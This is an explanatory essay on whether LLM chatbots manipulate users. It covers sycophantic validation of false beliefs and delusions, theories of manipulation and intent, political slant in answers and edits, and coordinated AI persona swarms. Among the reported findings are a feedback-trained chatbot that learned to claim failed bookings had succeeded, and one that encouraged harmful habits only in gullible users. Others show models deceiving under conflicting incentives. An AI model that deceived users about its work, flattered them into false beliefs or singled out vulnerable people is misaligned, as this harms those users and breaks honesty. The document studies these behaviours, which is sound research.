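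The other reason is that the chatbot may have kept him from changing his mind. Suppose a balanced conversation would have moved his support for nuclear power from 35 to 45, and the sycophantic one leaves it at 35. Sycophancy has lowered his support by 10 points relative to the balanced conversation, although his ratings before and after are identical. An experiment whose control group chats about travel would miss this effect. Iago would have been just as much a manipulator if Othello had already been jealous and Iago had only kept him from learning the truth.

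If the flattery affects neither his confidence nor what he would otherwise have come to believe, it is at most an attempt at manipulation.

### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

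A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For beliefs, they rated this potential severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
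| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In conversations that could distort users' beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. In some conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were stalking the user, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

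These rates are uncertain. Other Claude models did the classifying. Their ratings were within one level of human raters' judgements over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so random guesses would be that close about 60% of the time. Sharma and colleagues also treat the rates of actual harm as lower bounds, since people who later regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to go back and tell it.

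The figures also don't measure how often manipulation occurs, because the definition concerns what happens to the user. An honest error that leaves someone with a false belief counts as disempowering. The definition doesn't require pressure either, and the transcripts contain little sign of it. Some users asked Claude to write messages to a partner or an ex, sent them, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They had acted against their better judgement, as Noggle's account of pressure requires, but they had asked for the messages themselves.

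Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Thumbs-up were no more common than usual when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, presumably because many of them had noticed the result. A company that relied on ratings to find harmful conversations would therefore tend to miss the ones where the user is still convinced.

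### Delusions after heavy use

News stories have described people who developed symptoms of psychosis after using chatbots heavily. Sapatkin (2025) writes in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* that their number appears to be small, though nobody really knows. Psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and his colleagues examined 17 such reports. Morrin told Scientific American for *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that chatbots often mirror users' beliefs and build on them with little or no disagreement.

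In a review in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, Morrin writes that AI "might validate or amplify delusional or grandiose content", particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis, according to Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*, which summarises a Guardian report. He and a colleague had already seen patients whose chatbots validated their delusions, and the Claude transcripts show the same thing. This is direct evidence of validation, but it is still a hypothesis that validation makes delusions worse, and a more speculative one that it can start them in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

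Other explanations fit the news reports too. Someone who is becoming ill may spend whole nights talking to a chatbot because of the illness. Isolation, lack of sleep or drugs could cause both the heavy use and the delusions. Coincidence alone would produce many cases. If two people in 10,000 developed psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI, there would be 140,000 new cases a year among 700 million users, and journalists would hear about the most dramatic ones.

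It is more plausible that chatbots worsen existing delusions than that they cause new ones. In the Claude transcripts, beliefs typically became more elaborate during the conversation, and the sycophancy experiments show a milder rise in certainty among ordinary participants. Researchers cannot ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to a chatbot that agrees with everything, so a team in London simulated such conversations with eight models and sixteen scenarios. According to an article from McGill University, some models protected users better than others, but many papers on the subject have not been peer reviewed. The simulations suggest that developers can reduce the validation, though its effect on illness is still unknown.

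### Users who want agreement

Many users of sycophantic chatbots get the kind of response they asked for. In the Claude conversations with distorted beliefs, people usually sought validation and built on it. It seems odd to call granting their request manipulation.

This objection is right for some requests. A man who asks for a pep talk before a job interview knows that the chatbot will tell him he'll do well. He doesn't take its praise as an assessment of his chances, so it doesn't mislead him. Cohen might still call this manipulation, since he uses the word for many harmless ways of soothing people's insecurities, but he wouldn't think it bad.

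People who ask whether they were right in a quarrel usually want an impartial judgment. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the approving model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", about as often as those who had talked with the disapproving one. They may have hoped to hear that they were right, but the answer was only useful to them if the model could have said they were wrong. One could test this by telling users that the chatbot would have approved of whatever they had done. Most people with a quarrel would presumably lose interest in its answer, while a man who wanted a pep talk before an interview would probably still want it.

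The hardest cases involve users who believe that others are persecuting them and keep asking Claude whether they are crazy. They want reassurance, but they also need an honest answer more than almost anyone. A person who falsely reassured them to keep them coming back would be playing on a weakness, which is manipulation on Rudinow's definition even if they begged for the reassurance. But his definition requires an attempt to influence someone, and it is not obvious that a developer is attempting this when it trains a model on users' approval and the model learns to agree with them.

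## Whether manipulation needs an intention

Much of the influence of LLMs is unplanned. A developer that trains a model on users' approval, for example, may never have decided to flatter anyone. Nobody told the models in *DeliberationBench* to change people's opinions, and nobody seems to have planned the slight lean of ChatGPT's election answers towards each user's own party. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation requires an intention to influence, and so does Hanna and Renzo's. If these definitions are right, much of LLMs' influence on people's beliefs can't be manipulation, even if it closely resembles it.

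### People who don't know they are manipulating

It is doubtful that even human manipulators must intend to lead anyone astray. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about how. A manipulator need not be aware of having this aim. For example, a father who wants his daughter to study medicine might say whatever seems to work, from remarks about his weak heart to praise for a cousin who became a surgeon. He would be shocked to hear this called manipulation, but on Baron's view it may well be.

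The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne thinks Joan manipulates them, and that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Anyone who insists that manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny this, but they would then also have to say that small children never manipulate their parents, since a small child may be too young to form the complicated intentions that some definitions require.

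These cases help less with machines than they seem to. Jessica Pepp and three other philosophers report in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk (2022), that Manne finds it plausible that Joan's presents would not be manipulative unless she had some manipulative end, perhaps an unconscious one. On this view, Joan can manipulate without being aware of it, but she still needs a motive, and it is disputed whether an LLM has any.

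### Judging influencers by their own standards

Those who require an intention also have to say what the manipulator must intend. On Noggle's 1996 account, manipulators try to move people away from what the manipulators consider ideal for those people. Werner (2024) objects in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* with the example of Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon lies to them and plays on their feelings, but he never tries to move them away from what he considers ideal for them, so on this account he never manipulates anyone. The account will count people as manipulators less often the more self-centred their idea of what is good for others is.

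Innocent behaviour can also count as manipulation on this account. In another of Werner's examples, a racist school principal believes that a student from an oppressed group should remain uneducated. One day, out of professional habit, he is helpful and informative to her. By his own standards he has led her astray, so his helpfulness counts as manipulation.

Companies can easily make a milder version of Egon's mistake. The managers of a companion app may sincerely believe that lonely people are better off the longer they talk with it, and that some guilt about leaving is appropriate. They could then have the app plead with users to stay, and this would not be manipulation in Noggle's 1996 sense.

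Noggle has since suggested using the influencer's standards to decide whether a person is guilty of manipulation, and objective standards for public policy. Werner worries that "manipulation" would then mean two unconnected things. That seems acceptable when regulating chatbots, because a regulator mainly has to decide which replies to prevent. Werner's criticism is also compatible with other intention requirements, since he accepts that a guilty state of mind could be one condition among several.

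### Whether a machine can manipulate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests different notifications and layouts on a website's users and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. The algorithm could easily settle on methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately.

One response is that this is not manipulation, because nothing in the algorithm intends it. Requiring an intention distinguishes manipulation from accident. Pepp and colleagues give the example of Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and a groundless fear, but it doesn't manipulate her. But if manipulation requires an intention, a company could avoid manipulating its customers by letting software choose the methods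 and not looking at what it chose.

The opposite response is that manipulation requires no intention. Allen Wood thinks that the free market and the institution of advertising manipulate people, although neither has a mind. The argument is that an influence does the same damage to someone's thinking whether or not anyone intended it. But this view has to explain why other mindless things that affect people, such as mud, don't manipulate them too.

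Pepp and colleagues propose that an influence is manipulation only if the behaviour behind it occurs partly because that behaviour tends to have that influence. This excludes the mud, since the fear it causes plays no part in why it looks like a crack. An advertising algorithm meets the condition, since it shows someone a pair of shoes because people like her tend to click on them. Joan also meets it, since she gives the presents partly because they produce guilt.

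Whether a chatbot's behaviour meets this condition depends on how the behaviour arose. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, the default model offered people number sequences that fitted their guesses. If training had favoured such replies because users like confirmation, the replies would meet the condition. If the model produced the sequences only because they are common in its training text, they would be more like the mud.

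Meeting the condition doesn't show that anyone is to blame. Some orchids have flowers shaped like female wasps because that shape attracts male wasps. A biologist might call that manipulation, but nobody would blame the orchid.

One compromise is that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, as a crime scene "suggests" a burglary without having an opinion. The philosopher Sven Nyholm calls such influence "manipulation-like". People can then criticise and regulate it without settling whether machines have minds. However, a company might welcome the weaker label, since a rule against manipulation might not cover manipulation-like influence. Pepp and colleagues prefer to redefine manipulation without intentions, because they think the concept should help us find sources of repeated, systematic harm. They also think regulators can judge an influence more reliably than they can judge a state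 of mind.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, still requires manipulators to have a particular attitude, but that attitude is negligence rather than intention. On his carelessness account, manipulators choose a method because it is effective, not because it reveals reasons to the other person. He compares this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, in which speakers don't care whether what they say is true, whereas liars intend to communicate something false.

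The account has the advantage of covering both trickery and pressure. A salesman who exaggerates and a teenager who nags may both be indifferent to whether they are showing anyone a reason. The account also fits the system Hackenburg and colleagues built to send whichever candidate reply had the highest predicted effect. But it may cover too much, since a man who wears cologne on a date also chooses it because it works.

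The account is also difficult to apply to a machine, because an LLM can be careless only if it ought to care about people's reasons. A rock shows no concern for anyone's reasons, but we don't call it careless, because nobody expects it to care. Pepp and colleagues make this point about a similar condition of Baron's.

The fault may instead lie with a designer who took too little care to keep the system from influencing people in manipulative ways. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several possible sources of an AI system's intention, including its designers' aims, its users' aims and, as in negligence law, its foreseeable effects. Faulting the designer puts the responsibility on someone who can bear it, but carelessness is usually a different wrong from the deliberate act. A driver who kills a pedestrian while reading his phone has not committed murder, and a careless designer may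 likewise have let people come to harm without manipulating them.

Klenk also argues that someone can be manipulated without a manipulator. In his view, behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If a bad dream had convinced Othello that his wife was unfaithful, his jealousy would have been tragic, but not the result of manipulation, because nobody had wronged him. On this view, whether an LLM's users are manipulated depends on what they are entitled to, not on whether the LLM has intentions. Many would say they are entitled to at least an honest answer.

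### What researchers can observe instead

Researchers who test AI systems need something easier to observe than a state of mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if influencing them increases its reward, the score it is trained to increase. One way to find such incentives is to draw a diagram of what causes what. If a chatbot's reply affects the user's mood, the mood affects the user's rating, and the rating determines the reward, the chatbot has an incentive to influence moods. But it may not act on this incentive, for instance because it has had too little training.

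Carroll and colleagues say a system has "intent" when it reliably acts on an incentive. On their definition, it intends an effect if we can understand its behaviour as involving reasoning or planning about how that effect serves some objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for the system's safety.

One possible test for intention is to change what a behaviour achieves and see whether the behaviour changes too. Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with users who say goodbye. If it switches from pleading to joking with users whom pleading drives away, it is behaving as though it aimed to prolong conversations. If it pleads with everyone regardless of the effect, it may only be repeating a pattern learned from romantic novels.

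This is close to Pepp and colleagues' condition, since both require the behaviour to depend on its effect. But their condition concerns why the behaviour arose, while this test concerns whether it would adapt now. A chatbot whose training rewarded pleading could meet their condition and still fail the test.

Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including and excluding intent. If a definition leaves it out, a system counts as a manipulator even if it does something manipulative only once, while trying out behaviour at random. Including intent means researchers have to measure it, and they don't yet agree how. Harm is no easier to measure, because people's opinions also change without AI, and deciding which changes are harmful is partly a political question.

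### How training on approval can teach deception

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training can produce influence that nobody asked for. In one of their experiments, a chatbot helped simulated users book tickets. The training went as follows:

1. The chatbot tried to make a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see.
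2. The chatbot replied. An LLM's replies vary, so some admitted the error more plainly than others.
3. Another model, playing the user, gave feedback equivalent to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It tended to dislike replies that mentioned the error.
4. An algorithm adjusted the chatbot's weights to make the replies with good ratings more likely and those with bad ratings less likely. The adjusted chatbot then went through the same steps again.

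The chatbot started out as a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to be safe, and nobody told it to deceive anyone. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through when they hadn't. In other conversations, it tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by casting doubt on the weather in New York.

In another setting, users told the chatbot about temptations such as drug use. The researchers made only 2% of these users gullible or overdependent, and only those users rated replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour highly. The chatbot learned to encourage them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A company that checked a random sample of a hundred conversations would expect about two to involve such users.

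Attempts to prevent this were only partly successful. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, made little difference to the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking experiment, the chatbot trained on filtered conversations stopped lying about bookings and talked people out of them more often.

The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified encouraging harmful behaviour by appealing to the user's well-being, much as Egon might. If the model sincerely believed those justifications, it would not be manipulating anyone on Noggle's 1996 account. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent. The way the model singled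 out gullible users is better evidence of intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. But real people do sometimes reward the wrong replies. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave Claude a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations that could distort their beliefs. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human ratings taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

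More recent work suggests that some models often deceive without being told to, but that training does not inevitably cause this. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro often deceived when it had only an incentive to do so, while Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived much less with only an incentive than when instructed to deceive. Further training in honesty reduced the deception, and training that favoured the company's interests did not significantly increase it. But the training experiments were small and used only a few models.

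### Model, developer, operator and user

The booking chatbot is the clearest example of a model that might itself be manipulating people. It lies because users rewarded its lies, so the lies meet Pepp and colleagues' condition. If manipulation requires an intention in the ordinary sense, whether the chatbot manipulates people depends on whether LLMs have intentions, which no experiment has settled. On Klenk's account, it depends on whether a machine can be careless.

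A developer might train its chatbot on users' ratings, hoping to make it more useful, and never check which replies earn a thumbs-up. It wants to please its customers and doesn't mean to mislead them, so on a strict intention requirement it manipulates nobody. Whether it was careless depends on what it could have foreseen, and it would struggle to claim it didn't know of the danger now that researchers have published work on it. If the developer's own tests show that the chatbot flatters vulnerable people, and it releases the chatbot anyway because they come back more often, its conduct fits Baron's combination of an aim and recklessness about the means.

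The operator's intention is usually easier to establish, because operators write instructions. An energy company that secretly tells a chatbot to promote nuclear power plainly intends to influence people, so whether it manipulates them depends on the other marks of manipulation, such as hiddenness or bad reasons. A company that only tells its chatbot to maximize newsletter sign-ups is harder to judge. If the chatbot uses guilt because guilt works best, the company intended the sign-ups but not the guilt. A definition that requires an intention to use bad reasons or pressure would clear the company, but Baron's and Klenk's accounts would not.

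Users can be manipulators too. If a man asks a chatbot for a message that will make his sister feel guilty about moving abroad, and sends it to her, he manipulates her on almost any account that counts guilt trips as manipulation. The chatbot resembles a ghostwriter, and whether it also manipulates her again depends on whether machines can manipulate. The man's responsibility doesn't excuse the developer, which could have trained the model to refuse or to suggest a kinder message.

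### Influence that nobody can avoid

Nudges are defended on the grounds that choices have to be framed somehow, and developers and operators can say the same of a model's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that bumping into people is unavoidable in a crowded subway car, but this doesn't excuse a deliberate shove. That reply works against an energy company that chooses a slant to change people's minds, but it doesn't directly apply to a developer that never chose a slant and only trained its model on what users liked.

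That developer is more like a passenger who carries a ladder through the crowded car without looking. He doesn't mean to hit anyone, but he could have avoided most of the bruises he caused, so he can't excuse them by saying that some bumping was unavoidable. Some candidate has to come first in an answer about an election, but a developer can randomise the order or make sure that it doesn't depend on the user's politics. Refusing all influence would go too far. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't affect what students believe. Students can agree to that influence because they know what it is for. A user whose chatbot has learned to favour his own party hasn't had the chance to agree, and if the developer knows about the bias and keeps it because users like it, the influence is no longer accidental.

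## What changes when millions are influenced at once

ChatGPT's election answers lean slightly towards the user's own party. That would hardly matter if only one person saw them, but hundreds of millions of people use such systems, and some researchers worry more about the number of users than about any single conversation. In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan suggest that the main risk may be the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content rather than the persuasiveness of each message.

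### Three meanings of "at scale"

People who say that LLMs manipulate the public at scale may have any of these in mind:

- Widespread manipulation: someone manipulates a great many people, one by one. A companion app that plays on the loneliness of a million users does this.
- Accumulated influence: many small influences, each innocent in itself, add up to a large change in what a population believes.
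- Power over opinion: one company, government or person becomes able to move public opinion, whether or not they ever do so.

Under the definitions discussed so far, the number of people influenced does not affect whether the influence is manipulation. Those definitions concern what an influence does to a particular person, such as whether it gives her a bad reason or makes her worse off if she refuses. Manipulating a million people is worse than manipulating one, but the test is the same for each of them. If a chatbot tells each of a million users one true and relevant fact about gun control, it has not manipulated any of them, even if the law changes as a result.

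A company can have power over people's opinions without using it to influence them. People can reasonably object to such power even when it isn't used, as a tenant might object to a landlord keeping a spare key without accusing him of burglary. Chaudhary and Penn (2024) raise this kind of objection in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*. They argue that technology companies are placing LLMs between people and the web, and that whoever runs this infrastructure could use it to steer people and make what they read more uniform. Much of their argument is about what this position would make possible, but a company that actually used it to hide a slant in its answers would be manipulating its users individually, at least on the hidden-influence account.

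### One voter in a hundred

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election between Adams and Baker, and 3 million of them ask a chatbot about it first. Suppose the chatbot causes one in a hundred of these users, or 30,000 people, to switch candidates. (For simplicity, this assumes that a one-point shift on an opinion scale changes one vote in a hundred, which may not be the case.) The effect on the result depends on which way these people switch.

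| The chatbot argues | Switch to Adams | Switch to Baker | Change in Adams's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Adams, whoever is asking | 30,000 | 0 | +60,000 |
| Against each user's own candidate, electorate split 50–50 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Against each user's own candidate, Adams ahead 55–45 | 13,500 | 16,500 | −6,000 |

A lead of 60,000 votes is 0.6% of the total, which could decide a close election. When the chatbot argues against everyone's existing view, the same number of people change their vote, but the changes largely cancel out. The net shift is 30,000 votes multiplied by the gap between the candidates' initial shares. If Adams starts 10 points ahead, he loses a net 3,000 votes to Baker.

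Opposing chatbots cancel each other out less completely if one side is easier to persuade. In Lin's US experiment, according to figures from CBS News, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters about 1.6 points further than the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters. If equal numbers on each side had talked with the opposing chatbot, average support would have moved about 0.8 points towards Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a summary of the research, reports that the chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at mobilising supporters. If both parties used them equally, most of the persuasion would therefore run in opposite directions.

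Kalla's stealth chatbot also argued against each participant's existing view, so even a much larger effect would have mostly cancelled out across a divided public, whereas a slant that is the same for everyone would not. Influence towards people's existing views doesn't favour one side either, though it may push the sides apart. The Princeton slant was of this kind, and it appeared again, less clearly, in Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026).

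Some errors don't cancel out across conversations either. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in tests of seven chatbots, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude, for example, gave voters in a Michigan district registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers partly used a developer interface, but the researchers said they had compared it with the ordinary website and found similar results. Someone who misses the deadline because of such an answer can't vote, and an error in another conversation doesn't restore that vote.

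In the example with Adams and Baker, the effect on the result depends little on whether the chatbot manipulated anyone. A chatbot that argued against everyone could have tricked 30,000 people without changing the result, while one that favoured Adams could have changed it with honest arguments.

### Whether a public can be manipulated when nobody in it is

An electorate makes decisions, so perhaps someone could interfere with its judgement without interfering with any individual voter's. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that a crowd's combined judgement can be better than an expert's, but this depends on people judging independently. A chatbot can reduce that independence while helping most of the people who use it.

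Suppose 1,000 people guess the weight of an ox. Each is typically wrong by 20 kg, some too high and some too low, so their errors mostly cancel and the average of their guesses is typically off by about 0.6 kg (20 ÷ √1,000). Now they all consult a chatbot whose estimate is 5 kg too high, and each moves halfway towards it. The typical individual error falls to about 10 kg, but the average is about 2.5 kg too high, four times as far off as before.

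The chatbot has made the crowd's judgement worse while making its members better informed. If the 5 kg error was unintentional, it would be odd to say that anyone manipulated the crowd. If the operator chose it to move the average, he gave each of 1,000 people a false figure, which the ordinary definitions of manipulation already cover.

Other cases that look like manipulation of a public also tend to involve tricking individuals. Suppose a company runs 500 fake accounts, each of which posts one accurate argument for a new airport in a different local forum. Although the arguments themselves mislead nobody, the company has tricked any reader who thinks the author lives nearby, and any councillor who counts the posts and concludes that residents want the airport.

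People also talk of manipulating an election by redrawing district boundaries, which need not deceive or pressure any voter. Here the word means something closer to rigging, and the complaint is that the procedure is unfair. Someone who cares mainly about collective decisions might want to count this as the same wrong as manipulating voters, much as Allen Wood says markets manipulate people. But if "manipulation" covered both, calling something manipulation would no longer imply anything about how voters formed their beliefs.

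### Edits that change a post's stance

The best evidence that different LLMs share a slant comes from editing rather than persuasion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine LLMs from five model families human-written Twitter posts on contested topics such as abortion, feminism and atheism. They asked the models to improve the writing while preserving its meaning. Classifiers then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after the edit.

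The edits shifted the posts' stance in consistent directions. One of Google's Gemma models moved posts towards "in favour" on every Twitter topic except atheism, whichever side the author had taken. Edits by models from different companies tended to lean the same way. The Oxford Internet Institute, where most of the team work, reports in its July 2026 summary of the study that the edits shifted posts towards positions including gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against others including atheism and the death penalty.

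Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict how it will slant the posts it edits. The correlation between the two was only 0.41. For example, the models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but tended to slant posts against it.

The results so far measure texts, not people. The classifiers scored each post by how closely it resembled human posts for and against, so if one side's supporters write more formally, polishing a post could look like a change of stance. To check their measure, the researchers added ideological viewpoints to the models' instructions, and the scores moved as expected. For example, conservative instructions weakened or reversed the lean on abortion. The scores therefore reflect real differences in stance, though polish could still explain part of the shift. Writers can also reject an edit, but many might not notice a small change that leaves them on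 the same side.

### From edited posts to simulated publics

Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to work out what such edits might do to a population. In each round, everyone updates their opinion as follows:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they see

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give their initial opinions. The AI affects opinions because people read posts it has edited, which are closer to its preferred position than the originals.

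Suppose opinion averages 0.40, and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.80. The first edits raise the average post to 0.44, a shift of 0.04. People who read these posts become slightly more favourable and write more favourable posts, which the AI edits again. If λ is 0.3, average opinion settles at about 0.48, a shift nearly twice as large as the first. If λ is 0.1, it settles at 0.59, past the midpoint. But if λ is 0.6, it settles at 0.425, a shift of only 0.025, which is smaller than the first. The network therefore amplifies the slant only if λ is fairly low, meaning that people are fairly easy to influence.

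The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter accounts, using the slants they had measured in Gemma's edits but drawing the users' opinions and stubbornness from assumed distributions. When 60% of users let the AI edit all their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by 8.9 times the slant of a single round of edits, the largest result across the settings the researchers tried.

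Nobody has observed this amplification in real people. The model also leaves out everything people learn from outside the network, and few users would have an AI edit everything they post. LinkedIn offered a feature like this for more than two years and discontinued it shortly after the researchers submitted their paper.

### One line in Grok's instructions

On X, users can press a button to have Grok explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature from the prompt that X publishes and tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok explained each post five times, making three claims each time, and GPT-5.4 classified the stance of each of the 1,170 claims.

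When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most supported it and 4% opposed it. A claim was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38).

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The slant depended on the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives. Without it, the remaining slant was not statistically significant, although a test on 78 posts could miss a small one. Here too, the study measured Grok's output and did not test whether the explanations changed any reader's mind.

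The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and there is no evidence that anyone at X wanted this result, so it isn't manipulation under definitions that require intention. But it shows how easy it can be to gain power over opinion, since whoever writes the prompt can edit one sentence and change what every user of the feature reads. The researchers could find the sentence because X publishes the prompt.

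### Whether people who use LLMs grow more alike

If models lean in similar directions, the people who use them may start to write and think more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which help from LLMs made people's writing more similar and influenced the views they expressed. Because participants were assigned at random, the result can't simply reflect who chooses to use an LLM. The views in a text written with an LLM's help may not be the writer's own, although in Jakesch's co-writing experiment the model's slant also appeared in participants' answers to a later survey.

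It is less clear how much people pick up from ordinary conversation with a model. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) measured how much ChatGPT and its users adopted each other's style in real conversations in eight languages. On a measure based on types of words, ChatGPT adapted to its users roughly two to three times as much as they adapted to it. The users adapted a little, but this doesn't show that they wrote differently afterwards. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) cites research in which the influence of AI carried over into later conversations between people. It also argues that AI could make people less likely to separate into like-minded groups.

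*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, argues that models favour common ways of writing and reasoning, and that these become still more common as people absorb them. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a similar loop. In it, a shared assistant may make each writer easier to understand but reduce the variety among writers, while a personalised assistant can preserve that variety. For opinions, personalisation would replace a common slant with one that follows each user's existing views.

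The evidence that people's prose is converging is much stronger than the evidence that their opinions are. Even if opinions did converge, that would not show that anything had gone wrong, since people who consult the same accurate encyclopedia also come to agree more.

### Coordinated AI personas

Schroeder, David Rand and 20 co-authors fear a more deliberate use of LLMs. A single operator could run thousands of AI personas, each with its own memory and writing style. This "swarm" could join online communities, test which messages work, and make it seem that many independent people agree. People often rely on what others seem to think, so the swarm might persuade them without a good argument. Under most definitions, this would be widespread manipulation, because the coordination is hidden and the apparent agreement is a bad reason to believe anything.

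Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities, not as things that have already happened. They also discuss Russia's Internet Research Agency, which used human-run Twitter accounts to try to influence American voters in 2016. However, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI will remove the limits of human staff, but more posts won't necessarily reach the other 99% of users. The Zurich experiment on Reddit is better evidence for their concern, because its AI accounts took part in real discussions for months without members realising what they were.

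*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which LLMs played 200 Reddit users over 50 rounds of discussion, joined by 80 AI agents that argued against the majority view. The share of simulated users taking the agents' side rose by 33.2 percentage points on capitalism, 21.5 on Brexit and 12.5 on abortion, but only 0.5 on feminism. On abortion, adding 5 or 20 agents instead of 80 had no detectable effect. When the researchers withdrew the 80 agents after 10 rounds, almost all of the effect disappeared, but when they withdrew them after 30 rounds, a shift of 5.5 points remained.

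An operator with 80 agents among 200 people controls nearly three in ten participants, which would be difficult on a large platform. In another simulation, however, a single agent in a group of 50 raised the opposing share from 10% to 43% when everyone could see its posts. An agent's visibility may matter more than the number of agents, or the LLMs playing people may be easier to sway than real people. No human took part, so we can't tell from the simulation which explanation is right.

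*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components of such swarms are emerging, but that widespread use of fully autonomous swarms is not yet proven. It distinguishes these from fake personas that human operators still direct. AI developers have documented some simpler influence operations. Hinds and colleagues describe one in which accounts linked to China used AI to write divisive posts on both sides of the political spectrum. Such posts might leave average public opinion unchanged but still make people more hostile to one another.

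### Getting people to listen

Sceptics reply that a persuader first has to reach people. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An advertisement that moves viewers by 1 point and reaches half the electorate would shift average opinion by 0.5 points, while a chatbot that moves people by 10 points but talks with only one voter in a hundred would shift it by 0.1.

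*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with an LLM and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, including the cost of getting people's attention. It also estimates that the ordinary methods are much easier to scale up. In the paper's experiments, LLMs were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Newer models may be more persuasive, which would lower the cost per persuaded voter but wouldn't get more people to start a conversation.

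Competing messages limit the effect further. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the effect of a chatbot depends on what people would otherwise have seen. If a campaign uses a chatbot to reach voters it would otherwise have reached with an advertisement, the chatbot's effect is only the difference between its influence and the advertisement's. *Don't Panic Yet* finds that generative AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that people had predicted. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, worries more that careless use of AI by governments and news media will erode people's trust in them.

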